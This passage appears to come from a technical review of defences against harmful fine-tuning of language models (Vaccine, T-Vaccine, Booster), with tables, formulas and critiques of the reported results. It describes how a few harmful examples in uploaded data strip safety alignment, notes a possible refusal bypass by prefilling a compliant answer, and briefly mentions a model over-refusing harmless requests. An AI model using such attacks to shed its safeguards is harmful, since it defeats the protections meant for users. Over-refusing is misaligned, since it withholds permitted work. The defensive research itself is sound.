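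The number of adaptors also affects comparisons between defences. When both used one adaptor, Vaccine led SFT by 3.0 points on SST2. Comparing a two-adaptor Vaccine model with a one-adaptor SFT model would have made the lead look three times as large.

### Older methods with the same structure

Vaccine is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples altered to raise its loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced an early version for images, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Like Vaccine's shift, this solves the linearised problem in one step, but FGSM limits the largest change to any single entry instead of the shift's total length. With a limit of 1, the two-layer example would give the shifts (1, 0) and (0,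 1). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists a variant called "Fast Gradient L2", which rescales the gradient by its L2 norm, as Vaccine does.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that such training can fail. When they perturbed hidden layers whose values had no upper limit, the networks learned to make those values very large, so a shift of fixed size had little effect. Vaccine adds a shift of fixed size to the attention outputs, and its adaptors sit on the attention modules, so the model could in principle learn to enlarge those outputs in the same way. Huang and colleagues don't report whether it did. A provider can check by comparing the average length of the attention outputs after Vaccine with their length after SFT.

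Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) applies the same idea to the weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) minimise the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. SAM uses the same one-step formula, with the weight gradient in place of the embedding gradients, and also needs two backward passes per update. They aimed to improve accuracy on new data, not safety. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, SAM cut one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

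Vaccine's simulated attack differs from real harmful fine-tuning in two ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights, as SAM's perturbation does, and a single weight change ΔW produces the drift ΔWx for every token in every prompt. Vaccine instead chooses a separate shift for each token, even if no single weight change could produce that combination. It also searches for shifts that make the safe answer less likely, whereas harmful fine-tuning makes a harmful answer more likely. A shift that turns the refusal into gibberish would therefore satisfy Vaccine's objective, even though it doesn't resemble an attack.

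Vaccine's closest relative is latent adversarial training, or LAT, which also perturbs hidden embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use a min-max objective that Huang and colleagues describe as identical in form to their own. The methods differ in how they look for the shift:

- LAT uses projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient steps and brings the shift back within the limit whenever it goes over. This can find a more damaging shift than one step can, but every step needs its own backward pass.
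- Casper and colleagues shifted one layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, the fourth of 32, which they selected by trying several. Vaccine shifts the attention outputs of every layer.
- They also clipped the shifted values to the range found in the unshifted batch, so that the search stayed among embeddings the model might really produce. Vaccine's published algorithm has no such step.

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against failures developers had not foreseen, such as trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in training data. In one experiment, they trained the model on harmless and harmful BeaverTails answers, then applied LAT with only harmless ones. LAT suppressed the harmful text better than perturbing the word embeddings, but was worse at removing the trojans. They didn't then fine-tune the resulting model on harmful data, so the experiment doesn't test whether several gradient steps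 would protect better than Vaccine's single step. Huang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes targeted LAT, a later variant that addresses the gibberish problem by aiming the shifts at particular harmful behaviours instead of simply raising the loss.

### Choosing the perturbation intensity

Huang and colleagues tried six values of ρ on Llama2-7B, with SST2 as the customer's task. Alignment loss at the start and end means the loss before and after the customer's fine-tuning.

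| ρ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 54.4 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| Fine-tune accuracy | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| Alignment loss at start | 0.0040 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 0.0051 | 0.0059 | 0.0077 |
| Alignment loss at end | 0.0437 | 0.0300 | 0.0075 | 0.0065 | 0.0071 | 0.0089 |

Across the whole range, the harmful score falls by 10.2 points and accuracy by 5.4. Values up to 1 give no visible protection compared with SFT alone, which had a harmful score of 55.2 at the default settings. Going from 2 to 5 lowers the harmful score by 2.8 points and accuracy by 0.8. Going from 5 to 10 lowers the harmful score by another 2.0 points, but accuracy falls by 3.8. With 500 test prompts, small differences in harmful score could be chance, so the results support a range of about 2 to 5 more than any single best value. The example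 run in the public code uses 2.

As ρ increases from 2 to 10, the final alignment loss rises from 0.0065 to 0.0089, while the harmful score falls from 49.0 to 44.2. A provider that chose ρ by the lowest final loss would therefore pick 2, even though higher values give lower harmful scores.

The starting losses explain most of the rise. A larger shift makes the alignment examples harder to learn, so the model starts the customer's fine-tuning with a worse fit to them. Fine-tuning itself adds almost the same amount to the loss at ρ = 2 (0.0014) as at ρ = 10 (0.0012).

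The continued fall in the harmful score is harder to explain. Training against larger shifts may help the model refuse prompts it has never seen. The model may also have become worse at answering anything, as the drop in accuracy to 89.0% suggests. A sample answer from Huang and colleagues may illustrate this. When asked how to play Russian roulette, the Vaccine model explained how to download a game, and the moderation model labelled the answer harmless.

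A value of ρ that works for one setup may not work for another. The formula treats each layer's output as one vector, but a real batch has an embedding for every token. If the norm covers all of them, five examples of 100 tokens on a 32-layer model share ρ = 2 across 16,000 embeddings. If the perturbation were spread evenly, each embedding would move by only 2/√16,000, or about 0.016. Doubling the batch size would shrink that to about 0.011. A provider should therefore retune ρ after changing the batch size, example length or model, and each candidate value needs its own alignment run and simulated attack.

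Casper and colleagues also found no principled way to set the size of the shift in LAT. Akram and colleagues also report that a larger ρ reduced harmful content, but they tested ten prompts with one run per setting, so their result adds little evidence.

### Random noise instead of the gradient

Huang and colleagues tested several sizes of Gaussian noise on the embeddings, and none beat Vaccine's gradient-based shift on both harmful score and accuracy, although adding noise would save a pass through the model. Noise with a variance of 0.005 gave a harmful score of 56.0 and an accuracy of 73.8%. Vaccine at ρ = 2 had a harmful score 7 points lower and an accuracy 19.8 points higher.

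Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2014 why random noise is inefficient. Noise that averages to zero has an expected dot product of zero with the gradient g, so it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. In d dimensions, a random shift of length ρ typically changes the linearised loss by about ρ‖g‖/√d, while a gradient-based shift of the same length raises it by ρ‖g‖. A 100-token example has about 13 million embedding entries across the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, so √d is about 3,600, and random noise would have to be thousands of times as long to have a comparable effect.

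Noise that large also damages the other information in the embeddings. With a variance of 1, the harmful score fell to 16.6, far below anything Vaccine achieved, but accuracy fell to 46.6% on a two-label task, where guessing would get about half right.

The comparison fits the evidence that the direction of embedding drift matters more than its size. It also justifies the extra pass, which computes the gradient that supplies the direction.

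### Results by task and model

These results are for Llama2-7B. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, and accuracy on it is the share of the model's answers that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Task | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, Vaccine | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 52.8 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| AGNEWS | 52.6 | 41.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
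| GSM8K | 68.4 | 65.0 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 67.8 | 54.0 | 43.1 | 44.2 |

Huang and colleagues present these results as using the default settings, where the harmful ratio is 0.1. However, the SST2 figures match their results for a ratio of 0.05, so all of the results probably come from the milder attack.

Vaccine helped most on AlpacaEval, where the share of unsafe answers fell by 13.8 points with no loss of accuracy. AlpacaEval is also the most relevant task for a provider of chat assistants, because the customer's data consists of instructions and full answers. But more than half of the Vaccine model's answers to harmful prompts were still unsafe.

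On GSM8K, the gain of 3.4 points is close to what chance could produce. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 or 5,000 examples (the paper gives both numbers) and 50 passes, compared with 1,000 examples and 20 passes for SST2. At the same harmful ratio, the model trained on harmful examples at least ten times as often. This extra training may explain the small gain better than the mathematical subject matter does. The adaptor comparison complicates this explanation, because Vaccine had a larger lead on GSM8K there, 8.2 points at a harmful ratio of 0.1.

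Vaccine also lowered the harmful score on two other models fine-tuned on SST2, by 5.6 points on OPT-2.7B and 6.4 on Vicuna-7B. Huang and colleagues suggest that Vaccine works better on larger models. The 10-point drop on Llama2-7B fits this, but the drop on Vicuna-7B, which is the same size, was only slightly larger than on the much smaller OPT-2.7B.

Part of Vaccine's lead over SFT exists before any attack. After fine-tuning on clean SST2 data, the SFT model scored 48.6 and the Vaccine model 42.4, a gap of 6.2 points. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, the gap was 7.0. The harmful examples raised both scores by similar amounts, 6.6 points for SFT and 5.8 for Vaccine. At a ratio of 0.05, however, they raised the SFT score by 4.0 points and the Vaccine score by only 0.4. On this evidence, a Vaccine model gives fewer unsafe answers to begin with, but it is less certain that Vaccine also makes the model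 more resistant to harmful training.

### Cost

Vaccine roughly doubles the time per training step because it runs each batch through the model twice. On an A100 graphics processor, a step with Llama2-7B took 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.37 for SFT. Over 20,000 steps, alignment takes about four hours instead of two.

Vaccine used about 0.1 GB more memory than SFT, which needed 38.45 GB. This is roughly the space needed to store the shifts. For five examples of 100 tokens, the shifts across 32 layers have about 65 million entries, which take up 0.13 GB at two bytes each. The overhead should therefore grow with batch size and text length. On a 13-billion-parameter model, RepNoise, another alignment-stage defence, added 27 GB to SFT's memory use, while Vaccine added 0.04 GB.

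Huang and colleagues also tested a faster version, Accelerated Vaccine, which adds the shift once every τ steps and trains normally in between. With τ = 100, each step took only 2% longer than in SFT. The harmful score was 51.0, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for SFT.

Another result makes this saving hard to interpret. With τ = 10,000, a run of 20,000 steps includes only two shifted steps, yet the harmful score was still 6 points below SFT's. Two steps are unlikely to have such an effect, so probably either scores vary by several points between runs or the code differs from the published algorithm. A provider considering the saving should repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

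### Limits of the evidence

Huang and colleagues presented Vaccine at NeurIPS 2024. The paper has no error bars. In the conference's checklist, the team wrote that its experiments across many settings should establish statistical significance. Vaccine beat SFT on all four tasks and all three models, which supports the claim that it lowers the harmful score. But these comparisons don't measure how much a single result would change if someone repeated the experiment, and a provider needs to know that when choosing between two values of ρ.

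Huang and colleagues expect Vaccine to extend from SFT to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they lacked the computing resources to test this, because such training usually keeps several models in memory at once. Their results are therefore limited evidence about commercial models. Vaccine's objective would also need adapting, since a reinforcement-learning loss scores answers the model writes instead of comparing them with fixed safe ones.

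The Vaccine paper acknowledges that its fine-tuning tasks aren't the main uses of language models, and suggests testing conversational assistants and agents. It also suggests, but doesn't test, combining Vaccine with a filter during the customer's fine-tuning. If the hardened model resists harmful examples, those examples might stand out by their loss or embedding drift, and the provider could remove them or sample them less often.

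## Choosing which layers to perturb with T-Vaccine

Vaccine shifts the attention outputs of every layer. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether every layer needs this by varying how many of Llama2-7B's layers they perturbed, counting from the first. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.60, with about 20 layers perturbed, and was 23.75 with all 32 perturbed, as in Vaccine. Perturbing the last layers therefore seemed to weaken the defence. They built T-Vaccine on this result, and it perturbs only some of the layers at each training step.

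### The selection rule

Testing every combination of layers would take too many training runs, so Liu and colleagues instead estimated each layer's importance from its gradient norm on harmful data. They computed the loss on harmful prompts with harmful answers, then measured the L2 norm of its gradient with respect to each layer's hidden embedding. If this norm, s_l, is large, a small shift at layer l can greatly change the probability of the harmful answers. On Llama2-7B, the norms were larger in the first 20 layers than in the last 10, consistent with the earlier result.

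T-Vaccine divides each norm by the sum of all of them to get a sampling probability:

q_l = s_l / (s_1 + … + s_L).

Training then works as follows:

1. Every K steps, run a batch of harmful data forward and backward through the model and recompute the probabilities.
2. At each step, draw γ layers at random with these probabilities and freeze the rest.
3. Carry out Vaccine's two passes on a batch of alignment data, but shift and update only the γ layers, so that ρ limits the joint norm of their shifts alone.

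The default settings are γ = 8, K = 200 and ρ = 3. With 2,000 alignment examples, batches of ten and 20 passes, training takes 4,000 steps, so the program computes the probabilities 20 times. On average, it trains each layer in a quarter of the steps. T-Vaccine also needs a harmful dataset, of 200 examples by default, but uses it only to choose layers.

Suppose a model has four layers with gradient norms of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on harmful data. The norms add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With γ = 2, the program draws one layer with these probabilities and then another from the remaining three. Over many steps, it selects the first layer 72% of the time, the second 61%, the third 44% and the fourth 23%. The fourth layer's norm is a quarter of the first's, but the program selects it about a third as often. The preference for layers with larger norms weakens as γ rises and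 disappears at γ = 4, when the program selects every layer.

Suppose one step selects the first and third layers, and their gradients on the alignment batch have norms of 6 and 8. The joint norm is 10, so with ρ = 3 the shifts have lengths 1.8 and 2.4. The third layer gets the larger shift even though T-Vaccine selects it less often, because the size of a shift depends on the alignment data rather than the harmful data used for selection. The second and fourth layers get no shift and no weight update in this step.

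### How many layers to draw

Liu and colleagues tried six values of γ on Llama2-7B, with SST2 as the customer's task and a harmful ratio of 0.1.

| γ | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 20.36 | 14.97 | 14.17 | 15.77 | 14.37 | 14.17 |
| Fine-tune accuracy | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| Memory (GB) | 20.97 | 23.45 | 25.19 | 26.99 | 29.80 | 29.97 |

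Perturbing eight layers instead of five lowers the harmful score by 5.4 points. Beyond eight, the score stays within about one point of 15 while memory use keeps rising, so eight is a sensible choice.

In the same setup, Vaccine used 34.25 GB of memory, and T-Vaccine with eight layers used 32% less. Almost all of this saving comes from freezing layers. SFT without perturbation used 33.76 GB, so the perturbations account for only about half a gigabyte of Vaccine's total. A frozen layer needs no weight gradients or optimiser state, and the program can discard many intermediate values it would otherwise keep for the backward pass. A provider could probably save a similar amount by freezing layers at random during ordinary SFT.

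With this saving, training a 7-billion-parameter model takes just under 24 GB of memory, the capacity of a consumer graphics card such as the RTX 4090. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on a 48 GB card, and the memory use they measured would leave about 0.5 GB free on a 24 GB card with Llama2-7B and 0.1 GB with Qwen2-7B. Longer training examples would use that up. Recomputing the probabilities also requires gradients at every layer, so it may need a smaller batch on a 24 GB card.

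### The other settings

The remaining tests varied K, ρ and the size of the harmful dataset one at a time.

| Setting | Values tried | Harmful scores |
|---|---|---|
| K | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 | 16.97, 14.97, 16.97, 16.17, 14.57, 15.57 |
| ρ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 14.77, 16.17, 14.97, 19.76, 10.56, 16.57 |
| Harmful examples | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 | 13.97, 14.97, 18.76, 15.17, 15.77, 16.37 |

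None of these has a clear trend. K = 300 gave the same score as K = 100, although Liu and colleagues suggest that a low K makes the choice of layers unstable. They also suggest that a larger harmful dataset makes the estimates of layer importance less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure, because if each refresh uses a batch of ten, as the rest of training does, 20 refreshes use only 200 harmful examples whatever the dataset's size. The spread from 13.97 to 18.76 is therefore probably a rough measure of how much the harmful score varies between runs.

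The results vary too much to justify preferring ρ = 3 to 1 or 2. The lowest score is 10.56 at ρ = 5, but the neighboring scores are 19.76 at ρ = 4 and 16.57 at ρ = 6, so a provider should repeat the run before relying on that result. The accuracy figures for ρ are no help either, because five of the six are identical, in the same order, to those for K, which looks like a copying error.

### Results by model and task

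The customer's task is again SST2, with a harmful ratio of 0.1.

| Model | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, Vaccine | Harmful score, T-Vaccine | Accuracy, Vaccine | Accuracy, T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 68.26 | 34.13 | 25.55 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 30.94 | 23.75 | 14.97 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.58 | 4.59 | 4.02 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.59 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 93.4 | 92.8 |

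T-Vaccine lowered the harmful score by almost nine points compared with Vaccine on Gemma-2-2B and Llama2-7B, although it lost two points of accuracy on Gemma. The two methods were nearly equal on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B. Most of the scores are consistent with a test of 501 prompts, which would mean that on Qwen2-7B the SFT model gave 13 unsafe answers and the T-Vaccine model 12. This attack was too weak to show whether either defence helps Qwen2-7B. A useful test on that model would need more harmful examples or a higher learning rate.

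The gains on Llama2-7B were larger for other tasks. T-Vaccine lowered the harmful score from Vaccine's 27.54 to 9.58 on AGNEWS and from 34.33 to 17.96 on GSM8K. Both defences reached 14.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 17.6% for SFT, so the customer would get about a fifth fewer correct answers.

These harmful scores are much lower than those in the Vaccine paper, where SFT scored 55.2 on the same model, task and harmful ratio. Liu and colleagues used a different alignment dataset, an enriched version of BeaverTails, with larger batches and fewer passes. After fine-tuning on clean data, SFT, Vaccine and T-Vaccine all scored 1.2 or less, so their different scores at a harmful ratio of 0.1 reflect how well they withstood the harmful examples. This is clearer evidence of resistance than the Vaccine paper's results, where most of Vaccine's lead over SFT existed before any attack.

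### Whether layer choice explains the gain

T-Vaccine perturbs fewer layers than Vaccine, uses harmful data to choose them, and freezes the others. It was also run with ρ = 3 in these experiments, compared with ρ = 2 for Vaccine. Liu and colleagues report no ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) to separate the effects of these differences, but their published figures can still rule out some explanations.

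The larger ρ does not explain T-Vaccine's lower score, because T-Vaccine scored 16.17 at ρ = 2, still well below Vaccine's 23.75. A larger shift in each perturbed layer, which could arise because eight layers share the limit instead of 32, does not seem to explain it either. At ρ = 1, the root-mean-square shift per layer is 1/√8, or about 0.35, the same as Vaccine's 2/√32, and T-Vaccine scored 14.77.

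Sampling layers by gradient norm has no visible safety advantage over a fixed rule. Perturbing about the first 20 layers scored 14.60, and the full method scored 14.97. A provider with enough memory could use the fixed rule without a harmful dataset, but would have to find the right number of layers for each model.

The test with the first 20 layers is the best evidence that location matters, because it apparently changed only where the shifts went. But Liu and colleagues' explanation for the result is doubtful. They describe Vaccine's perturbation as uniform across layers, but it shifts each layer in proportion to its gradient. Suppose the gradient norms in the last ten layers are a third of those in the other 22. Vaccine then already gives those ten layers only 5% of the squared length of the total shift, and leaving them out would lengthen the other shifts by just 2.5%. That small a change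 is unlikely to lower the harmful score by nine points. Other possible explanations are that the alignment data produces a different pattern of gradients from the harmful data, or that the last layers are unusually sensitive to small shifts.

The results for γ also fit this explanation poorly. With the same assumed norms, T-Vaccine would draw about one of the last ten layers per step at γ = 8 and about three at γ = 17. If perturbing them did much damage, the score should have risen, but it fell from 14.97 to 14.17. At γ = 32, T-Vaccine becomes Vaccine, so the score should rise to around 24 somewhere between 17 and 32 layers. Liu and colleagues did not test that range.

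Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because T-Vaccine scored below Vaccine's 23.75 in all 21 configurations used to test γ, K, ρ and dataset size. But Vaccine's figure has no error bar, so the true gap could be smaller than nine points.

Freezing remains a plausible cause. Training each layer in only a quarter of the steps may stop the model from fitting its 2,000 alignment examples too closely, which might help it refuse new prompts. Three control runs, each with several random seeds, would separate the effects:

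- Draw eight layers with equal probability. If the harmful score stays near 15, the gradient norms add nothing.
- Keep the sampling and freezing but set ρ to zero. Any improvement over SFT then comes from freezing.
- Perturb the sampled layers but train all of them. If the improvement over Vaccine survives, it doesn't depend on freezing.

Liu and colleagues plot each layer's gradient norm only for harmful data. An early layer's output affects every later layer, so its gradient could be larger on any kind of text. A provider can check this with less compute by calculating the same norms on ordinary instructions, which takes one backward pass. If the two profiles look alike, the norm reflects a layer's depth and is weak evidence of its role in safety.

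### Other evidence about which layers matter

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used other methods to look for safety-relevant layers. They agree that layers differ in importance but disagree about which ones matter most.

*SoK* (2025) supports leaving out the last layers. It describes an experiment that interfered with neurons that seemed critical to safety and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. They succeeded 10.8% of the time with interference only in layers 2 to 8, 8.0% for layers 12 to 18, and 0.4% for layers 22 to 28. Interfering in all layers raised the rate to 46.8%, far more than the three groups combined, so safety in that model depended on neurons spread across many layers. The choice of layers mattered less for interventions on whole hidden embeddings, which are closer to Vaccine's shifts.

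*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) found that safe and unsafe examples were easier to tell apart in later layers. In a 26-layer model, numbered from 0, their internal features barely differed in layers 0 to 6 and separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23. The latter range corresponds to roughly layers 19 to 29 in a 32-layer model, most of which T-Vaccine's first-20 result would leave out. The study still supports using a subset of layers, since safety training that drew on four layers spread across the model produced 96.8% safe answers, compared with 92.4% when it drew on all 26.

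Two other studies favour the middle of the model. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) rescaled one layer at a time and measured how the number of refusals changed. The embeddings at layer 13 were best for finding ordinary training examples that weaken safety. The search began at layer 11, on the assumption that earlier layers lack "safety awareness", so it can't test the importance T-Vaccine gives them. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared embeddings before and after fine-tuning. In layers 15 to 19 of a 7-billion-parameter model, the changes specific to safety were 25% to 50% larger than the general changes. A probe on those layers could also detect whether the original model would refuse, but it stopped working after fine-tuning.

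The relevant unit may also be smaller than a layer. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module that each compute their own attention weights over the tokens. Many heads put much of their attention on one token, often the first. About half the heads did this more strongly on harmful answers than on refusals, and the number rose as the researchers added harmful examples to the customer's data. If heads in the same layer behave differently, a single gradient norm for the layer doesn't capture the difference.

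These methods measure different things, which may explain why they disagree. A probe shows where harmfulness is easy to read from the embeddings, and disabling neurons shows where the finished model depends on those neurons. Neither shows where a perturbation during alignment will make later harmful training less effective. For example, Lu and colleagues' drift penalty worked far better at the last layer than at earlier ones, although T-Vaccine's results suggest leaving the last layers unperturbed.

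## Using harmful examples during alignment with Booster

Booster includes harmful examples in the training loss, whereas T-Vaccine uses them only to choose which layers to perturb. Huang and colleagues now attribute the loss of safety to harmful weight updates instead of embedding drift. They define a harmful perturbation as one weight update in the direction that lowers the loss on harmful data. Booster trains the model so that such an update lowers this loss as little as possible. To simulate the update, the provider needs a harmful dataset, which Vaccine does not require.

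### The motivating experiment

In the experiment mentioned earlier, where purely harmful data broke Llama2-7B's alignment and SST2 did not, Huang and colleagues also tracked the loss on the harmful training examples and on unseen harmful examples. Training on harmful data sharply lowered both losses, while training on SST2 slightly raised them.

Gradient descent on a set of harmful examples lowers the loss on those examples by definition. The drop in loss on unseen harmful examples is more informative because it means the model learned something general about complying with harmful requests. A provider could therefore plausibly simulate an attack with harmful examples of its own.

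A harmful weight update also moves the hidden embeddings, so the two papers describe the same event at different points in the model, and the experiment doesn't show that Vaccine's explanation was wrong. Like the Vaccine paper, the Booster paper is inconsistent about how strong its causal claim is. Its abstract calls harmful perturbation "a probable cause", while a later passage calls it the root reason.

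Huang and colleagues noticed the small rise in harmful loss under SST2 and thought of another defence, which they left for future work. A provider could train the model so that ordinary fine-tuning raises the harmful loss steeply, which would offset the effect of any harmful examples in the same file.

### The objective

Let f(w) be the loss on the alignment dataset and h(w) the loss on the harmful dataset, for a model with weights w. Booster minimises

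f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)].

The first term is the ordinary safety alignment loss. Inside the bracket, h(w) is the current harmful loss, and the second h is the harmful loss after one simulated harmful perturbation. Dividing the gradient ∇h(w) by its norm fixes the perturbation's length at α. The bracket is therefore how much the perturbation lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that reduction.

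Suppose the model has a single weight w and the harmful loss is h(w) = ½(w − 5)², which is lowest at w = 5. At w = 0 the loss is 12.5 and the gradient is −5. Dividing the gradient by its norm gives −1, so with α = 0.1 the simulated step moves w to 0.1. The loss there is ½ × 4.9² = 12.005, so the bracketed term is 12.5 − 12.005 = 0.495.

A first-order Taylor expansion gives almost the same answer. For a small step,

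h(w − α∇h/‖∇h‖) ≈ h(w) − α(∇h·∇h)/‖∇h‖ = h(w) − α‖∇h‖,

so the bracket is approximately α‖∇h‖, or 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the example. Booster therefore penalises the slope of the harmful loss and flattens it around the aligned weights. SAM, the method that Foret and colleagues devised for better accuracy, also penalises a slope to first order, but it is the slope of the loss that training is trying to minimise.

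The harmful loss can be flat either on a plateau, where harmful answers are unlikely and small updates don't change that, or near its minimum, where the model already fits the harmful answers well. In the example, the bracket is only 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095 at w = 4, so minimising it alone would push w from 0 towards the minimum at 5, and only the alignment loss opposes this.

Huang and colleagues report what they call "a strange phenomenon". Over 10,000 steps of ordinary SFT alignment, the model's loss on the harmful dataset rose from 1.582 to 3.920, but with Booster it rose only to 1.736. They conjecture that the regulariser, the term weighted by λ, changes how safety training generalises to harmful data. A simpler explanation is that the objective favours a low harmful loss, because the gradient of a language model's loss tends to grow as the target tokens become less likely.

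If these losses are averages per token, the SFT model gives each token of a harmful answer a typical probability of about 2%, compared with about 18% for the Booster model. The Booster model still rarely produces such answers. On Gemma2-9B, its harmful score before any customer fine-tuning was 0.7, compared with 1.5 for SFT. Its refusals may depend mainly on how it begins its answers, in which case a user could bypass them by supplying the start of a compliant answer. Huang and colleagues don't report testing this.

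### One training step

Differentiating the second h requires the chain rule, because the simulated step itself depends on w. The exact derivative contains the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of h, which is far too expensive to compute for a language model. Booster leaves it out by treating the derivative of the stepped weights with respect to w as the identity. In Huang and colleagues' slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, this appears simply as "approximate ≈ 1". The update becomes

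w − η{∇f(w) + λ[∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)]}, where w′ = w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖.

The approximation is exact in the one-weight example, because the normalised gradient is −1 everywhere below the minimum. With many weights, the gradient's direction changes with w, and the approximation omits the effect of that change. The omitted part is proportional to α²/‖∇h‖ and the remaining part is proportional to α, so the omission matters little when α is small but more as training shrinks the harmful gradient.

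Each training step takes three forward and backward passes:

1. Draw a batch of alignment examples and a batch of harmful examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the alignment loss on the alignment batch.
3. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss on the harmful batch.
4. Move the weights a distance α against the normalised harmful gradient, and compute the harmful gradient again on the same harmful batch.
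5. Put the original weights back, combine the three gradients with the formula above, and update.

Steps 3 and 4 should use the same dropout seed, as with Vaccine's two passes. The regulariser relies on the difference between two nearly equal gradients, so dropout noise could obscure that difference, and λ would multiply the noise too.

Huang and colleagues trained a LoRA adaptor of rank 32 on 5,000 alignment examples for 20 passes in batches of ten, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and defaults of λ = 5 and α = 0.1. Alignment with Booster took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for SFT, 1.06 for Vaccine and 2.69 for RepNoise, a defence that pushes the embeddings of harmful data towards random noise. Booster used 57.86 GB of memory, 8.53 GB more than SFT, to hold the extra gradients and the harmful batch. Each customer's fine-tuning job then took 0.10 hours regardless of the defence used.

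### Results at the default attack

The main experiments use Llama2-7B, with SST2 as the customer's task and 1,000 uploaded examples. The table gives harmful scores, measured on 1,000 prompts.

| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 33.58 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 | 31.02 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 28.20 |
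| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 10.94 |

The paper's headline gains are averages, with Booster scoring 17.26 points below Vaccine and 20.08 below RepNoise. All four models scored nearly the same after clean fine-tuning, so the later gaps reflect how well each withstood harmful examples. With 1,000 test prompts, a score near 30 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so sampling error is far too small to explain a 20-point gap at the default ratio of 0.1.

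Booster did not reduce task accuracy. It averaged 93.0% on SST2 across the five ratios, compared with 90.4% for SFT. Most of that difference comes from the clean run, where the SFT model reached only 81.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the SFT model had overfitted to its alignment data and refused harmless requests.

The benefit varied much more between tasks. These are the results at a harmful ratio of 0.1:

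| Task | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, Vaccine | Harmful score, Booster | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| AGNEWS | 30.7 | 25.2 | 7.1 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 43.4 | 36.7 | 45.7 | 45.2 |

The GSM8K figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower figures, but its SFT result equals the appendix's at a ratio of 0.05, so the main text probably reports that milder attack. Booster's lead over Vaccine on GSM8K was only one point, and at a ratio of 0.05 Vaccine had the lower harmful score, 4.5 to Booster's 7.7.

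Booster barely helped on AlpacaEval, the task closest to a chat assistant's work. It lowered the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts by 4.0 points compared with SFT, but more than a third were still unsafe. This attack made 100 passes over 700 examples, for 7,000 steps and as many exposures to harmful examples, compared with 2,000 of each in the SST2 attack. The longer training may explain Booster's weaker result here better than the kind of data does.

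The paper overstates Booster's average gain across the four tasks. Its text puts Booster 19.68 points below RepNoise and 16.7 below Vaccine, but the averages in its table differ by 13.50 and 10.52.

Booster did well on newer models. On SST2, it cut the harmful score of Gemma2-9B from 64.3 under SFT to 11.2, and that of Qwen2-7B from 25.5 to 1.6, while Vaccine's scores were 45.0 and 16.8. On GSM8K, Booster's harmful scores were 2.3 on Gemma2-9B and 4.9 on Qwen2-7B, compared with 18.0 and 10.2 for Vaccine. Booster's narrow lead over Vaccine on GSM8K therefore seems specific to Llama2-7B.

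To check whether the training had worked as intended, Huang and colleagues tracked harmful loss during an attack with 10% harmful data. The Booster model started with a lower loss than the SFT model, but its loss fell more slowly, and by step 2,000 the SFT model fitted the harmful data much better. The slower decline therefore lasted well beyond the single step simulated in training, at least against this attack.

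### Tuning λ and α

Booster fails abruptly when either setting is too large. Huang and colleagues varied λ with α at 0.1:

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 27.0 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 77.2 |

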